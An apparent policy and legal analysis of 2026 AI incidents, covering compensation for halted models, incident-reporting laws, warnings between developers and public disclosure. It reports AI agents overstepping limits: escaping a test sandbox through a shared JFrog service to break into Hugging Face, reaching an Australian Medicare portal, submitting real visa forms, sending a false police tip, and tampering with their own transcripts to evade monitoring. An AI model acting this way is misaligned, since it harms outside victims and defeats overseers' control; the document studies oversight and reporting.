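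The June suspension seems to support the claim about customers. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers on 13 June, the day after Fable went offline, and published its weights three days later. By the last week of June, GLM models had 6.7 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic. *Quantitative Analysis* gives their earlier share as zero, although its daily figures imply nearly 2 per cent. Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that some experts thought the restrictions on Anthropic and the delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had increased demand for GLM-5.2. David Sacks, who had publicly defended the order against Anthropic, said of the Chinese model that "we cannot afford to do things that slow our companies down."

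But GLM-5.2 would have won customers even without the suspension, since it was a strong new model that cost about a sixth as much to run as its American rivals. The OpenRouter figures support this explanation. MiniMax, another Chinese developer whose models had not been suspended, lost 4.3 percentage points of share in the weeks when Anthropic lost 3.1. DeepSeek also lost share. The suspension probably helped Z.ai somewhat, but the size of the effect can't be determined from these data.

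Z.ai also had trouble taking advantage of its opportunity. Geo News notes that data-security worries keep many American banks and other regulated companies away from Chinese models. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies doubted that Z.ai had enough computing power to serve large customers reliably, according to Inc. Russia's report on GLM-5.2 (2026). The same report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 13 on a test of very long programming tasks, half the score of Opus 4.8, which was available throughout the suspension.

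The claim about the technical lead rests on a confusion between stopping a model's use and stopping research. The June order interrupted sales and barred some foreign staff from the models, but it did not stop Anthropic from developing new ones. OpenAI's later pauses, by contrast, did interrupt its own training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution estimated that the best Chinese developers were only a few months behind. If the gap was four months, even a complete 18-day stop to American research would have used up about 15 per cent of it. A six-month stop would be far more serious, unless China agreed to stop too.

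Leaving a dangerous model online can also help China. Tech Policy Press reports that American officials acted partly because they suspected that Chinese groups could use American models to attack important infrastructure. Chinese developers can also benefit through distillation, which means training their own models on an American model's outputs. Officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to Moonshot's Kimi K3 by talking about stolen American technology, and the administration alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable. Moonshot denies it. Just Security considers the allegation technically weak and quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks Fable came out too late to have had much influence on Kimi K3.

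Chinese developers are also subject to government rules. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop advanced AI from spreading, but that the United States could regulate it at home without stifling competition, as China and European countries do. Anthropic takes the competitive danger more seriously. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), the company warns in its prospectus that stricter Western rules could let rivals in less regulated places grow faster. That could happen over several years, but it is a poor reason to leave a model online for another week while people are using it to attack hospitals. The stronger argument about Chinese competition is that customers who fear another sudden order have a lasting reason to keep a Chinese model ready.

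### When must the government pay?

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. This applies most clearly when the government itself uses the property. During the Second World War, it took over a coal mine to prevent a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) the Supreme Court made it pay for the owner's resulting losses. The government would probably also have to pay if it took over a developer's servers to run a model for the army.

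When the government orders an owner to stop using property, courts usually decide whether it owes compensation by applying *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. The Supreme Court considered how much the owner had lost, whether the rule upset the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and what kind of action the government had taken. The Court decided the city owed nothing, partly because the owner could still run the station profitably.

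A temporary ban does not automatically require the government to compensate the owner, even if it stops all use of the property. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), planners had barred landowners near Lake Tahoe from building for 32 months while the agency worked out how to protect the water. The landowners argued that they had lost all use of their land for that period. The Supreme Court ruled that judges must consider the ban's effect over the property's whole life and apply the *Penn Central* factors, although it suggested that bans longer than a year deserve special scepticism.

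Anthropic would have had a weak claim to compensation for the 18-day suspension, because it kept the weights, sold its other models and got both suspended models back. The government could add that companies sell technology abroad knowing that export rules may change. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), a federal appeals court refused to compensate a gun importer after officials cancelled its import permits, because the importer had no property right to import the guns. Anthropic's best reply would be that it also lost its American sales, but a judge would have to agree that the order had left it no choice but to stop them.

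A company's claim for compensation would be stronger if officials halted its only model for two years. The company might lose all its customers, and the model would be obsolete by the time it returned. A judge would still consider why officials had acted, because the government owes no compensation for stopping a use of property that was already unlawful.

The government also has a defence when it destroys property to stop an immediate disaster. In *Bowditch v. Boston* (1880), firefighters blew up a building to keep a fire from spreading, and the Supreme Court denied the occupant compensation. The Court reached a similar result in *United States v. Caltex* (1952), after the US Army destroyed oil depots in Manila so that the advancing Japanese could not use them. An order to delete a model's weights to stop the model spreading out of control would resemble these cases. But officials would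 have to explain why deletion was necessary when the company could encrypt the weights and disconnect them.

The limits of this defence are unsettled. In 2024, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of a Texas woman whose house police had wrecked while trying to catch a fugitive. Justices Sotomayor and Gorsuch agreed with that decision but wrote that the Court had never decided whether or when such emergencies excuse the government from paying.

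Customers are even less likely to recover anything. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output, which made another company's contract to buy some of that steel worthless. The Supreme Court held in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) that the government had not taken the contract. A company that had paid a year in advance for a halted model would have to rely on the refund terms in its contract.

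A court can cancel an unlawful order to halt a model, but federal law generally doesn't let judges compensate the developer for lost sales. Officials therefore have little financial reason to avoid a mistaken halt. Congress could change this by requiring the government to compensate developers when a court finds that officials had no reasonable basis for an order. Compensating them for justified halts too would be a mistake, because they would then have less reason to prepare fallback models and fix dangerous weaknesses early.

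## How do warnings reach the government and other AI companies?

Officials can consider halting a model only once they know it has caused trouble, and at first only the developer may know. California and the EU require developers to report the most serious incidents. But the public learned about the incidents of 2026 from researchers, government testers, victims and voluntary company statements. GovAI takes this as a sign of important gaps in the reporting laws. None of these laws requires a developer to warn its competitors.

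### Four sets of reporting rules

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count as critical:

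- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

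Large developers must regularly send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Those that break the law face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*, in the San Francisco Public Press, reported that before the governor signed the New York bill, it also covered incidents that had only the potential to cause serious harm. Legislators later rewrote it to follow California's definitions closely, so New York will receive reports of much the same incidents as California, but sooner.

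The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act sets deadlines for developers that sign it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm, counting from when they learn that their model was involved. On 20 July, OpenAI, which has signed the code, linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. If the Act covered the test, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report. GovAI confirms that OpenAI notified EU authorities.

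American cybersecurity law will soon require many more incident reports, but mostly from victims. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but it takes effect only when CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, publishes a final rule. The White House was still reviewing that rule on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*. The rule is expected to apply from early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. CISA estimated that the proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, including information technology companies (Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, which encourages everyone else to do so.

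| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or similar in 24-hour cases | Exempt from public-records requests |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | New office in the state's Department of Financial Services | State records law protects trade secrets |
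| EU AI Act (in force) | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets |
| CIRCIA (rule pending) | Substantial cyber incident at an organisation in a critical sector | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA | Exempt from public-records requests; courts cannot admit the report as evidence |

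If CIRCIA had applied in July, Hugging Face might have had to report the attack, but it could not have told CISA whose model was responsible. OpenAI might have had to report too, because its agents also broke into its own research network.

### Why California did not require a report about Hugging Face

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three kinds of critical incident.

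The fourth is less clear. SB 53's exclusion for safety evaluations applies only to those designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI's test measured hacking. Sixteen days after Snow spoke, METR reported that agents had tampered with some of their own transcripts. The state could argue that this subverted OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI could answer that the tampering was small in scale and did not demonstrate a higher risk of catastrophe. The state therefore has an arguable but far from certain case that OpenAI had a duty to report.

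San Francisco Public Press reports that California's legislators chose this narrow trigger, weakening a provision on hacking so that it applied only when physical harm occurred. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Wiener is running for Congress and has an interest in saying so, but he is probably right about the reporting duty. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours when a model's unrequested behaviour increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now wants the state to strengthen SB 53.

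The Office of Emergency Services says that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is reasonable, because AI agents break minor rules constantly and a small state office could not read a report about each one. A sensible compromise would be to require a report whenever a model gets into an outside organisation's systems without permission. Few such incidents would be trivial, and the developer would not have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe before reporting.

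### Medicare, visas and a false police tip

Every deadline in the table starts when a company discovers an incident or has reason to believe one occurred, so no deadline starts if the company doesn't notice the incident.

In June 2026, AI agents from OpenAI gained access to a Medicare portal run by Services Australia, which administers the country's public health insurance. OpenAI notified Australia in September, 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a comment article by an executive at the security company Mitiga. The 84 days include the time OpenAI took to notice the breach as well as the time it took to report it. None of the laws in the table would have required OpenAI to tell Australia, because each requires reports to officials in its own jurisdiction.

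Anthropic disclosed another case in October. It had asked a model to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government. If it had spotted the first applications in May, it could have blocked the model's access to the website before August.

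Another of Anthropic's test models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. The company didn't notice until late September, 72 days later, and told the police in early October. The police complained about a delay of roughly two months, but nearly all of it came from slow detection. A 24-hour reporting deadline would have saved only a few days. Better monitoring would have helped much more. So would a reliable way for websites to identify whose agent they are dealing with, which GovAI recommends. With such identification, Hugging Face might have known on the first day which company to call.

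### What Washington now asks for

The White House responded to the visa case within days. Its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers they must disclose incidents immediately, and its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 15 October the task force put Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, in charge of designing a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Members discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting, so the demand for prompt notice has no legal force of its own. Developers may still feel obliged to comply, because the official who runs export controls has said he could use those controls against a company that ignores the government's voluntary testing scheme.

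Michael is an awkward choice for this job. He negotiated for the Pentagon against Anthropic and then supplied the risk assessment behind Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. A company that has just discovered an embarrassing failure will wonder how he might use its report.

On 16 October, three federal agencies published guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents in training and testing. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules, controls or security. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. (The document refers to AI as "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term.)

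The Medicare and visa cases seem to fit the definition of a control incident. A jailbreak does not, because the agencies treat an action as instructed if an attacker directed it. Michael's planned system is supposed to cover jailbreaks.

Three of the ten practices are about reporting. A developer should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised, including organisations used only to reach the final target. It should then meet its legal reporting duties. After that, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it should voluntarily tell the NSA and CAISSI, the NIST centre that tests AI models, what the agent did without authorisation and why. The last practice is about telling the public.

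The TechRadar article objects that the agencies wrote their advice for AI developers, although about half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party. The advice on notifying victims partly answers this objection. The article makes a better argument that victims need their own records, because an agent may alter its developer's logs and would find it harder to alter logs it never had access to.

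All ten practices are voluntary. National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, so a victim suing for negligence might cite a company's failure to follow them. Among the measures written specifically for AI incidents, only SB 53 and the EU AI Act currently legally require reporting.

### What a competitor needs to know

A warning to another AI company should describe the technique, the signs that someone has used it (known as indicators), and the software or safeguard it affects. In July, OpenAI could have told rivals that its agents were passing messages through a shared service running JFrog's software and using flaws in that software to reach the internet. The indicators might have included the outside addresses the agents contacted. Any developer using the same software for its own tests could have searched its logs the same day.

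OpenAI could have made this warning just as useful to rivals without disclosing its test questions, the abilities of its unreleased research model, the names of people whose credentials the agents had found, or the finished attack code.

Jailbreaks are hard to describe safely because the exact prompts a rival would want for testing its own safeguards are also what an attacker would want. Anthropic summarised the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in Fable as asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which is not enough detail for a rival to run a proper test. One solution is for a trusted tester such as CAISSI to try the prompts on each company's model and tell each company privately how its own model did.

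The risk of spreading the method grows with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking a warning, the risk of a leak would be about 6 per cent with six recipients and about 40 per cent with 50. A developer can reduce the risk by sending full details only to companies that run the affected component, and a general description to everyone else. Security teams already use the Traffic Light Protocol, a standard set of colour labels, to mark how far a recipient may share information. The labels range from red, for named people only, to clear, for anyone.

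### Has the information-sharing law expired?

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in 2015 so that companies could warn each other about attacks without fearing lawsuits. The act lets companies share threat indicators and defensive measures with one another and with the government, even when other laws would prohibit it. It protects them from liability for sharing, exempts the exchange from federal antitrust law and preserves trade-secret protection for what they give the federal government. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat.

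The act's original term ended in September 2025. It lapsed for several weeks, and Congress has since kept it in force through short extensions. Byte Back (2026) reported a further extension from 30 January to 30 September 2026. Unless Congress has extended it again, new warnings no longer have these protections, although the act still protects information shared before it expired. A company should check whether the act is in force before relying on it.

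Even when it is in force, the act covers some AI incidents more clearly than others. It clearly covers the attack on Hugging Face, because agents broke into computers. It probably doesn't cover a jailbreak that makes a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, because no computer is under threat. Coverage is less clear for a jailbreak that produces code for cyberattacks. If Congress renews the act for longer, it could settle this by adding ways of defeating an AI model's safeguards to the definition of a threat indicator.

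Companies can still share warnings without the act, but their lawyers will be more cautious. Antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, and courts become suspicious when rivals exchange information about prices or business plans. But the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) advised in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Developers should be fairly safe if their warnings leave out prices, customers and release dates. Release dates are the easiest to reveal by accident, because an engineer explaining a flaw may mention that it will delay the next model.

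### Secrets, lawsuits and classified information

A company can lose legal protection for a trade secret if it doesn't take reasonable care to keep it secret. A confidentiality agreement signed in advance largely solves this problem, and a warning rarely needs to include anything as valuable as a training method.

Liability is a bigger deterrent to reporting. Hoefer notes that a candid report records what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, which would all help a plaintiff or prosecutor. The worry is realistic after the summer of 2026, since California has sued OpenAI and the FTC is investigating the company. National Law Review advises companies to consider running investigations under a lawyer's direction so that the findings remain privileged. That may protect the company in court, but it also gives lawyers a reason to stop engineers from sharing the findings.

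GovAI proposes experimenting with safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly. A fair objection is that a developer might report an incident just to escape responsibility for it. CIRCIA offers a reasonable compromise, under which a court cannot use the report as evidence but a victim can still prove the same facts from the company's ordinary records.

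The government sometimes has a warning that it cannot easily share. If the NSA learns from spying that a foreign group has a jailbreak, it cannot show the intelligence to most engineers at AI companies because they lack security clearance. Officials can often write an unclassified version that describes the technique without revealing how they learned about it. But this takes time, and the company may not believe them without some evidence, as happened in June when officials failed to persuade Anthropic that a jailbreak was serious.

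Export law should be less of an obstacle. The EAR's controls on technology for breaking into computers exempt vulnerability disclosure and cyber-incident response, so a developer should not normally need a licence to tell a Canadian engineer about a software flaw. It is uncertain whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under this exemption.

### Warning each other and pausing together

A developer that receives a warning may decide on its own to suspend a model. But if several developers agree to suspend their models, they are agreeing to supply less, and courts often condemn such agreements between competitors without examining their benefits in detail.

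A good safety reason may not protect AI companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from discussing prices until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competition on price would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the antitrust laws are based on the assumption that competition benefits the public, and only Congress can make an exception.

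Developers could argue that a short pause should be treated differently. Suppose four companies discover the same flaw and agree to disable one function for 48 hours while they all repair it. They would still compete on everything else, and the agreement would end once the repair was finished. A judge would probably weigh the agreement's benefits and accept it. An agreement to stop training new models for six months would face much greater legal risk, because the companies would be giving up their main form of competition. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, which makes cases between these two examples harder to judge.

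The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act would not help, because it protects companies that exchange information about a threat or help each other with it, but does not permit them to divide markets or boycott anyone. Developers have safer options. They can jointly ask the government to halt all their models, because antitrust law generally leaves companies free to petition officials together. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a planned agreement, though its answer does not stop customers from suing for three times their losses. The Defense Production Act provides a defence for voluntary agreements that the President approves, if Congress has renewed the act.

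### The Frontier Model Forum

The main private channel between American developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the forum announced that all six companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and worrying new capabilities. Because the companies agreed to the terms beforehand, they don't have to negotiate confidentiality during an emergency.

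The forum works only if members choose to share warnings, and they are often rivals. Amazon's warning to Anthropic about Fable is encouraging, but Amazon was also one of Anthropic's largest investors. A company has less reason to help a competitor in which it owns no stake, especially if the competitor's trouble would bring it customers. But members know that a jailbreak found in one model may also work on their own, so each benefits if the others routinely share what they find.

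The six signatories also leave out many of those who need warnings, including Chinese developers, smaller companies that adapt open-weight models, and victims such as Hugging Face and Services Australia.

### What the Paris call adds

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris, known as the Paris call. The governments include France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and the companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary attended the meeting (ABC Color, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas*, 2026), but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit.

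The declaration explicitly supports sharing information between AI companies, as well as between companies and governments. The last of its three main commitments is to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but the details are weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing timely information about serious ones, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They set no deadline and name nobody to receive a warning. The governments make a firmer promise to give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels, which could alert officials to incidents that a company would prefer to hide.

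The declaration is not binding. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it lacks a means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology specialist at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. His criticism is fair, but a shared classification would still be useful, because a British official who receives a warning from Canada needs to know whether "serious" means the same thing in both countries.

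### Should the government pass warnings on?

A government relay could solve several of these problems. A developer would send one report to an agency, which would remove the company's name and secrets and forward the technique to everyone at risk. CISA's Chris Butera told MeriTalk that what one organization detects helps protect others. Rivals would have no reason to talk directly, so the antitrust risk would be lower. The agency could also reach companies outside the Frontier Model Forum, add what intelligence services know, and notice when three companies have separately reported the same flaw.

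In 2024, CISA led a four-hour exercise in which companies and officials rehearsed responding to a cyberattack involving an AI system and looked for ways to share information (SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*). NIST plans to study what AI incident reports should contain and to set up a community for exchanging lessons, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

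But developers may not trust a relay run by people who can punish them. The October guidance asks developers to inform two agencies, one of which is the NSA. The NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones, so it may prefer to keep a useful technique secret. Foreign developers might also fear that American officials would warn American companies first.

Aviation has a tested way to deal with the problem of trust. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar system for AI could send reports of near misses to CAISSI, while reports of serious attacks would still go to agencies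 with enforcement powers. CAISSI is a less natural choice than NASA was because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which shut out Anthropic's foreign customers in June. Congress would have to forbid the department from using the reports to impose export controls.

A relay would also be too slow for the first hours of an attack. In July, OpenAI needed to call Hugging Face directly as soon as it recognised its own agents, and JFrog needed details of the flaws in its software to fix them. Other developers could have waited a day for an agency to prepare a careful warning, as long as it reached them before their own agents found the same way out.

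## What should the public be told, and what may be kept secret?

After an AI model incident, officials and developers could disclose that it happened, whom it affected, why the government acted and how someone could repeat it. Hiding the incident rarely protects anyone except the people responsible for it. But there is a strong case for keeping a working method secret, because publishing it may lead to another attack.

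### Separating the facts from the recipe

Attackers learn little from an announcement that an incident took place, since they already know what they did, but customers and other developers can use it to check their own systems. Investigators may still want to watch an unsuspecting intruder for a few days, and confirming a foreign operation may expose a spy. These concerns usually justify delaying an announcement or letting the victim make it, but not denying that anything happened.

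Victims need to know immediately, but the public doesn't always need their names. In its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI names Modal, a cloud company whose customer's application the agents exploited, but calls another affected service "Organization 1". OpenAI found no sign of harm there beyond the misuse of one user's account. If that is right, the public loses little by not knowing the name, although the service's other users can't tell that they should check their accounts.

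It is harder to decide whether the government's reasons should be public, because they may rest on intelligence. Officials can often publish a conclusion without revealing its source. Disclosing that a jailbreak makes a model write attack code reveals far less than publishing the prompts that do it.

Even secrecy about the method makes an incident harder to assess. In June, outside experts could not judge how serious the jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5 was without seeing exactly what Amazon's researchers had done.

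### Classification and freedom-of-information law

Under a 2009 executive order, officials can classify information if they can describe how its release would damage national security. They may not do so to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The National Security Agency could therefore classify its own analysis of a jailbreak, but not a developer's independent account of the same flaw. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment anyone creates it, even outside the government, but Congress has passed no similar law for AI.

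The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency refuses. Agencies can withhold classified records, confidential business information, some investigation files and anything another statute protects. They must still release whatever they can reasonably separate from the protected material.

Export law is one of those other statutes. The Freedom of Information Act still applies to the Commerce Department's export work, but the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section on export controls (50 USC 4820) requires the department to withhold information "submitted or obtained" in connection with licences, investigations and its other export work, unless the Secretary finds that releasing it is in the national interest. In *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003), the D.C. Circuit let the department use an earlier version of this rule to refuse a research group's request for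 licensing data, even though the statute requiring secrecy had expired and the President was keeping its rules in force under emergency powers.

Section 4820 less clearly covers an "is informed" letter like the one Anthropic received, because the department wrote the letter rather than obtaining it from someone else. The department could reply that the section expressly protects decisions about licences, which are closely related. Either way, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have published the letter by finding that this served the national interest. The section doesn't forbid the recipient to talk about the letter, and Anthropic announced the order within hours. By contrast, a separate law often lets the FBI forbid companies to reveal its national security letters, which demand customer records.

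Section 4820 doesn't let the department withhold anything from Congress, and requires it to give export-control information to a committee with jurisdiction if the chair or the senior minority member asks. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, could therefore request the evidence behind the June order. The committee could publish what a company had submitted in confidence only if the full committee decided that secrecy was against the national interest. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter sent to Lutnick on 18 June, included an offer from four members of Congress to hear the answers in a classified meeting, but individual members cannot use section 4820 to demand information.

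Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, non-public information that companies submit would be exempt from federal, state, local and tribal freedom of information laws. The exemption doesn't mention the government's own order or its reasons for issuing it, so a journalist could request those, and officials would have to classify them or find another exemption to withhold them. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to explain an order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for that report and doesn't require anyone to publish it. Requiring a short public statement of reasons would be an easy improvement.

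### Trade secrets in government files

A developer may worry that an agency will reveal trade secrets from an incident report. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it gave the Environmental Protection Agency so it could sell pesticides. It sued when Congress let the agency publish much of this data and use it to assess rivals' products.

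The Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may have to pay for disclosing them. Whether Monsanto had a claim depended on what the law guaranteed when it submitted the data. From October 1972 to September 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so disclosing that data could be a taking that required compensation. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted before that period, when the law gave no guarantee, or after it, when the law openly allowed disclosure. Even where Monsanto had a claim, it could seek payment but could not use the Fifth Amendment to block publication in advance.

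Congress could therefore require AI incident reports and state in the same law which parts will become public. Promising confidentiality and then changing the rule for reports already filed would be riskier. The 1978 pesticide law is a useful model because it made safety data public but generally protected manufacturing processes, unless the agency found that disclosure was necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. An AI law could similarly make test results and descriptions of failures public while protecting training methods. Individual officials cannot make this choice themselves, because it is a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets without legal authority.

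### When can a court stop publication?

An agency that may keep a document secret usually cannot stop a newspaper from printing a leaked copy. In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the government had classified all 47 volumes of its Vietnam history as top secret, yet six of the nine justices ruled for the newspapers. Classification was not enough to block publication without proof of the harm it would do. Temporary orders from lower courts had still halted the *Times* series for 15 days. Justice White, who voted with the majority, added that the government might still prosecute the newspapers after they published.

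In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), by contrast, Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked an article by Howard Morland, a journalist who had worked out from unclassified sources and interviews how a hydrogen bomb operates. Warren had three main reasons: the article contained technical details instead of history, the Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed an injunction, and wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war. He also thought the public did not need those details to debate nuclear policy. The government dropped the case about six months later, so no appeals court ruled on his reasoning.

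A court would almost certainly have refused to stop Bloomberg from printing the June letter to Anthropic, because the letter discussed legal powers and contained no attack method. A tested set of prompts for making a model design a biological weapon would be much closer to *Progressive*. The government would still lack a statute like the Atomic Energy Act, and it would need to get a court order before someone posted the prompts online. It could more easily prosecute an official who had leaked classified material than block publication.

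### Telling victims and investors

Every American state requires companies to notify people when someone steals certain personal information about them, such as Social Security numbers. These laws often don't cover stolen source code. The duty to notify usually falls on the company that held the data. After an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, that company may have to write the notices even though the agent's developer has the best record of what the agent took. In the EU, a company must tell people about a breach of their personal data if the breach is likely to put their rights at high risk. A law requiring developers to give breached companies the relevant logs would help in both the US and the EU.

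A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule also requires listed companies to announce a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must describe what happened and the likely effect on its business, but can leave out technical details that would hamper its response. The Attorney General can delay the announcement if disclosure would create a substantial risk to national security or public safety. AI incident laws could copy this arrangement, because it makes companies disclose incidents early and requires a senior official to justify any delay.

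The rule would not have applied to OpenAI or Anthropic in the summer of 2026, because neither had listed shares. Reuters reported in June that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. The rule also concerns threats to a company's own systems, so it might not cover a model that attacked only outsiders. But the ban on misleading investors also applies to private companies that sell shares, so a developer could not raise money by describing a product as available while hiding an order to halt it.

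The First Amendment limits when the government can make companies speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let governments require businesses to give factual, uncontroversial information about their own services, as long as the requirement is justified and not too burdensome. A law requiring a developer to announce that its model had entered another company's systems should pass this test. Making the developer call its model "out of control" would be harder to defend, because experts disagree about what that means. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social-media companies report how they defined hate speech and misinformation, because those parts made the companies take positions on controversial subjects.

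### Repair first, publish later

Security researchers usually report a flaw to the software's maker first and publish it later, a practice known as coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Without a deadline, a company might leave its customers exposed indefinitely.

OpenAI followed this practice with JFrog, whose software its agents had exploited. It helped JFrog reproduce the flaws and checked that the repairs worked. OpenAI's August report then explained the flaws and listed the public catalogue number of one, CVE-2026-66384, which other users of the software can search for. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report contains no code. Hugging Face's own technical account, from late July, includes specific lines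 of code. This difference was reasonable because Hugging Face was describing an attack on its own systems and could decide which details were safe to release.

The US government has a conflict of interest when it finds a security flaw in a product, because it could report the flaw to the maker or keep it for spying. It decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules it published in 2017. An agency submits a newly discovered flaw to a board drawn from several departments. The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw and how valuable it is for intelligence. The rules favour disclosure, and each year the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

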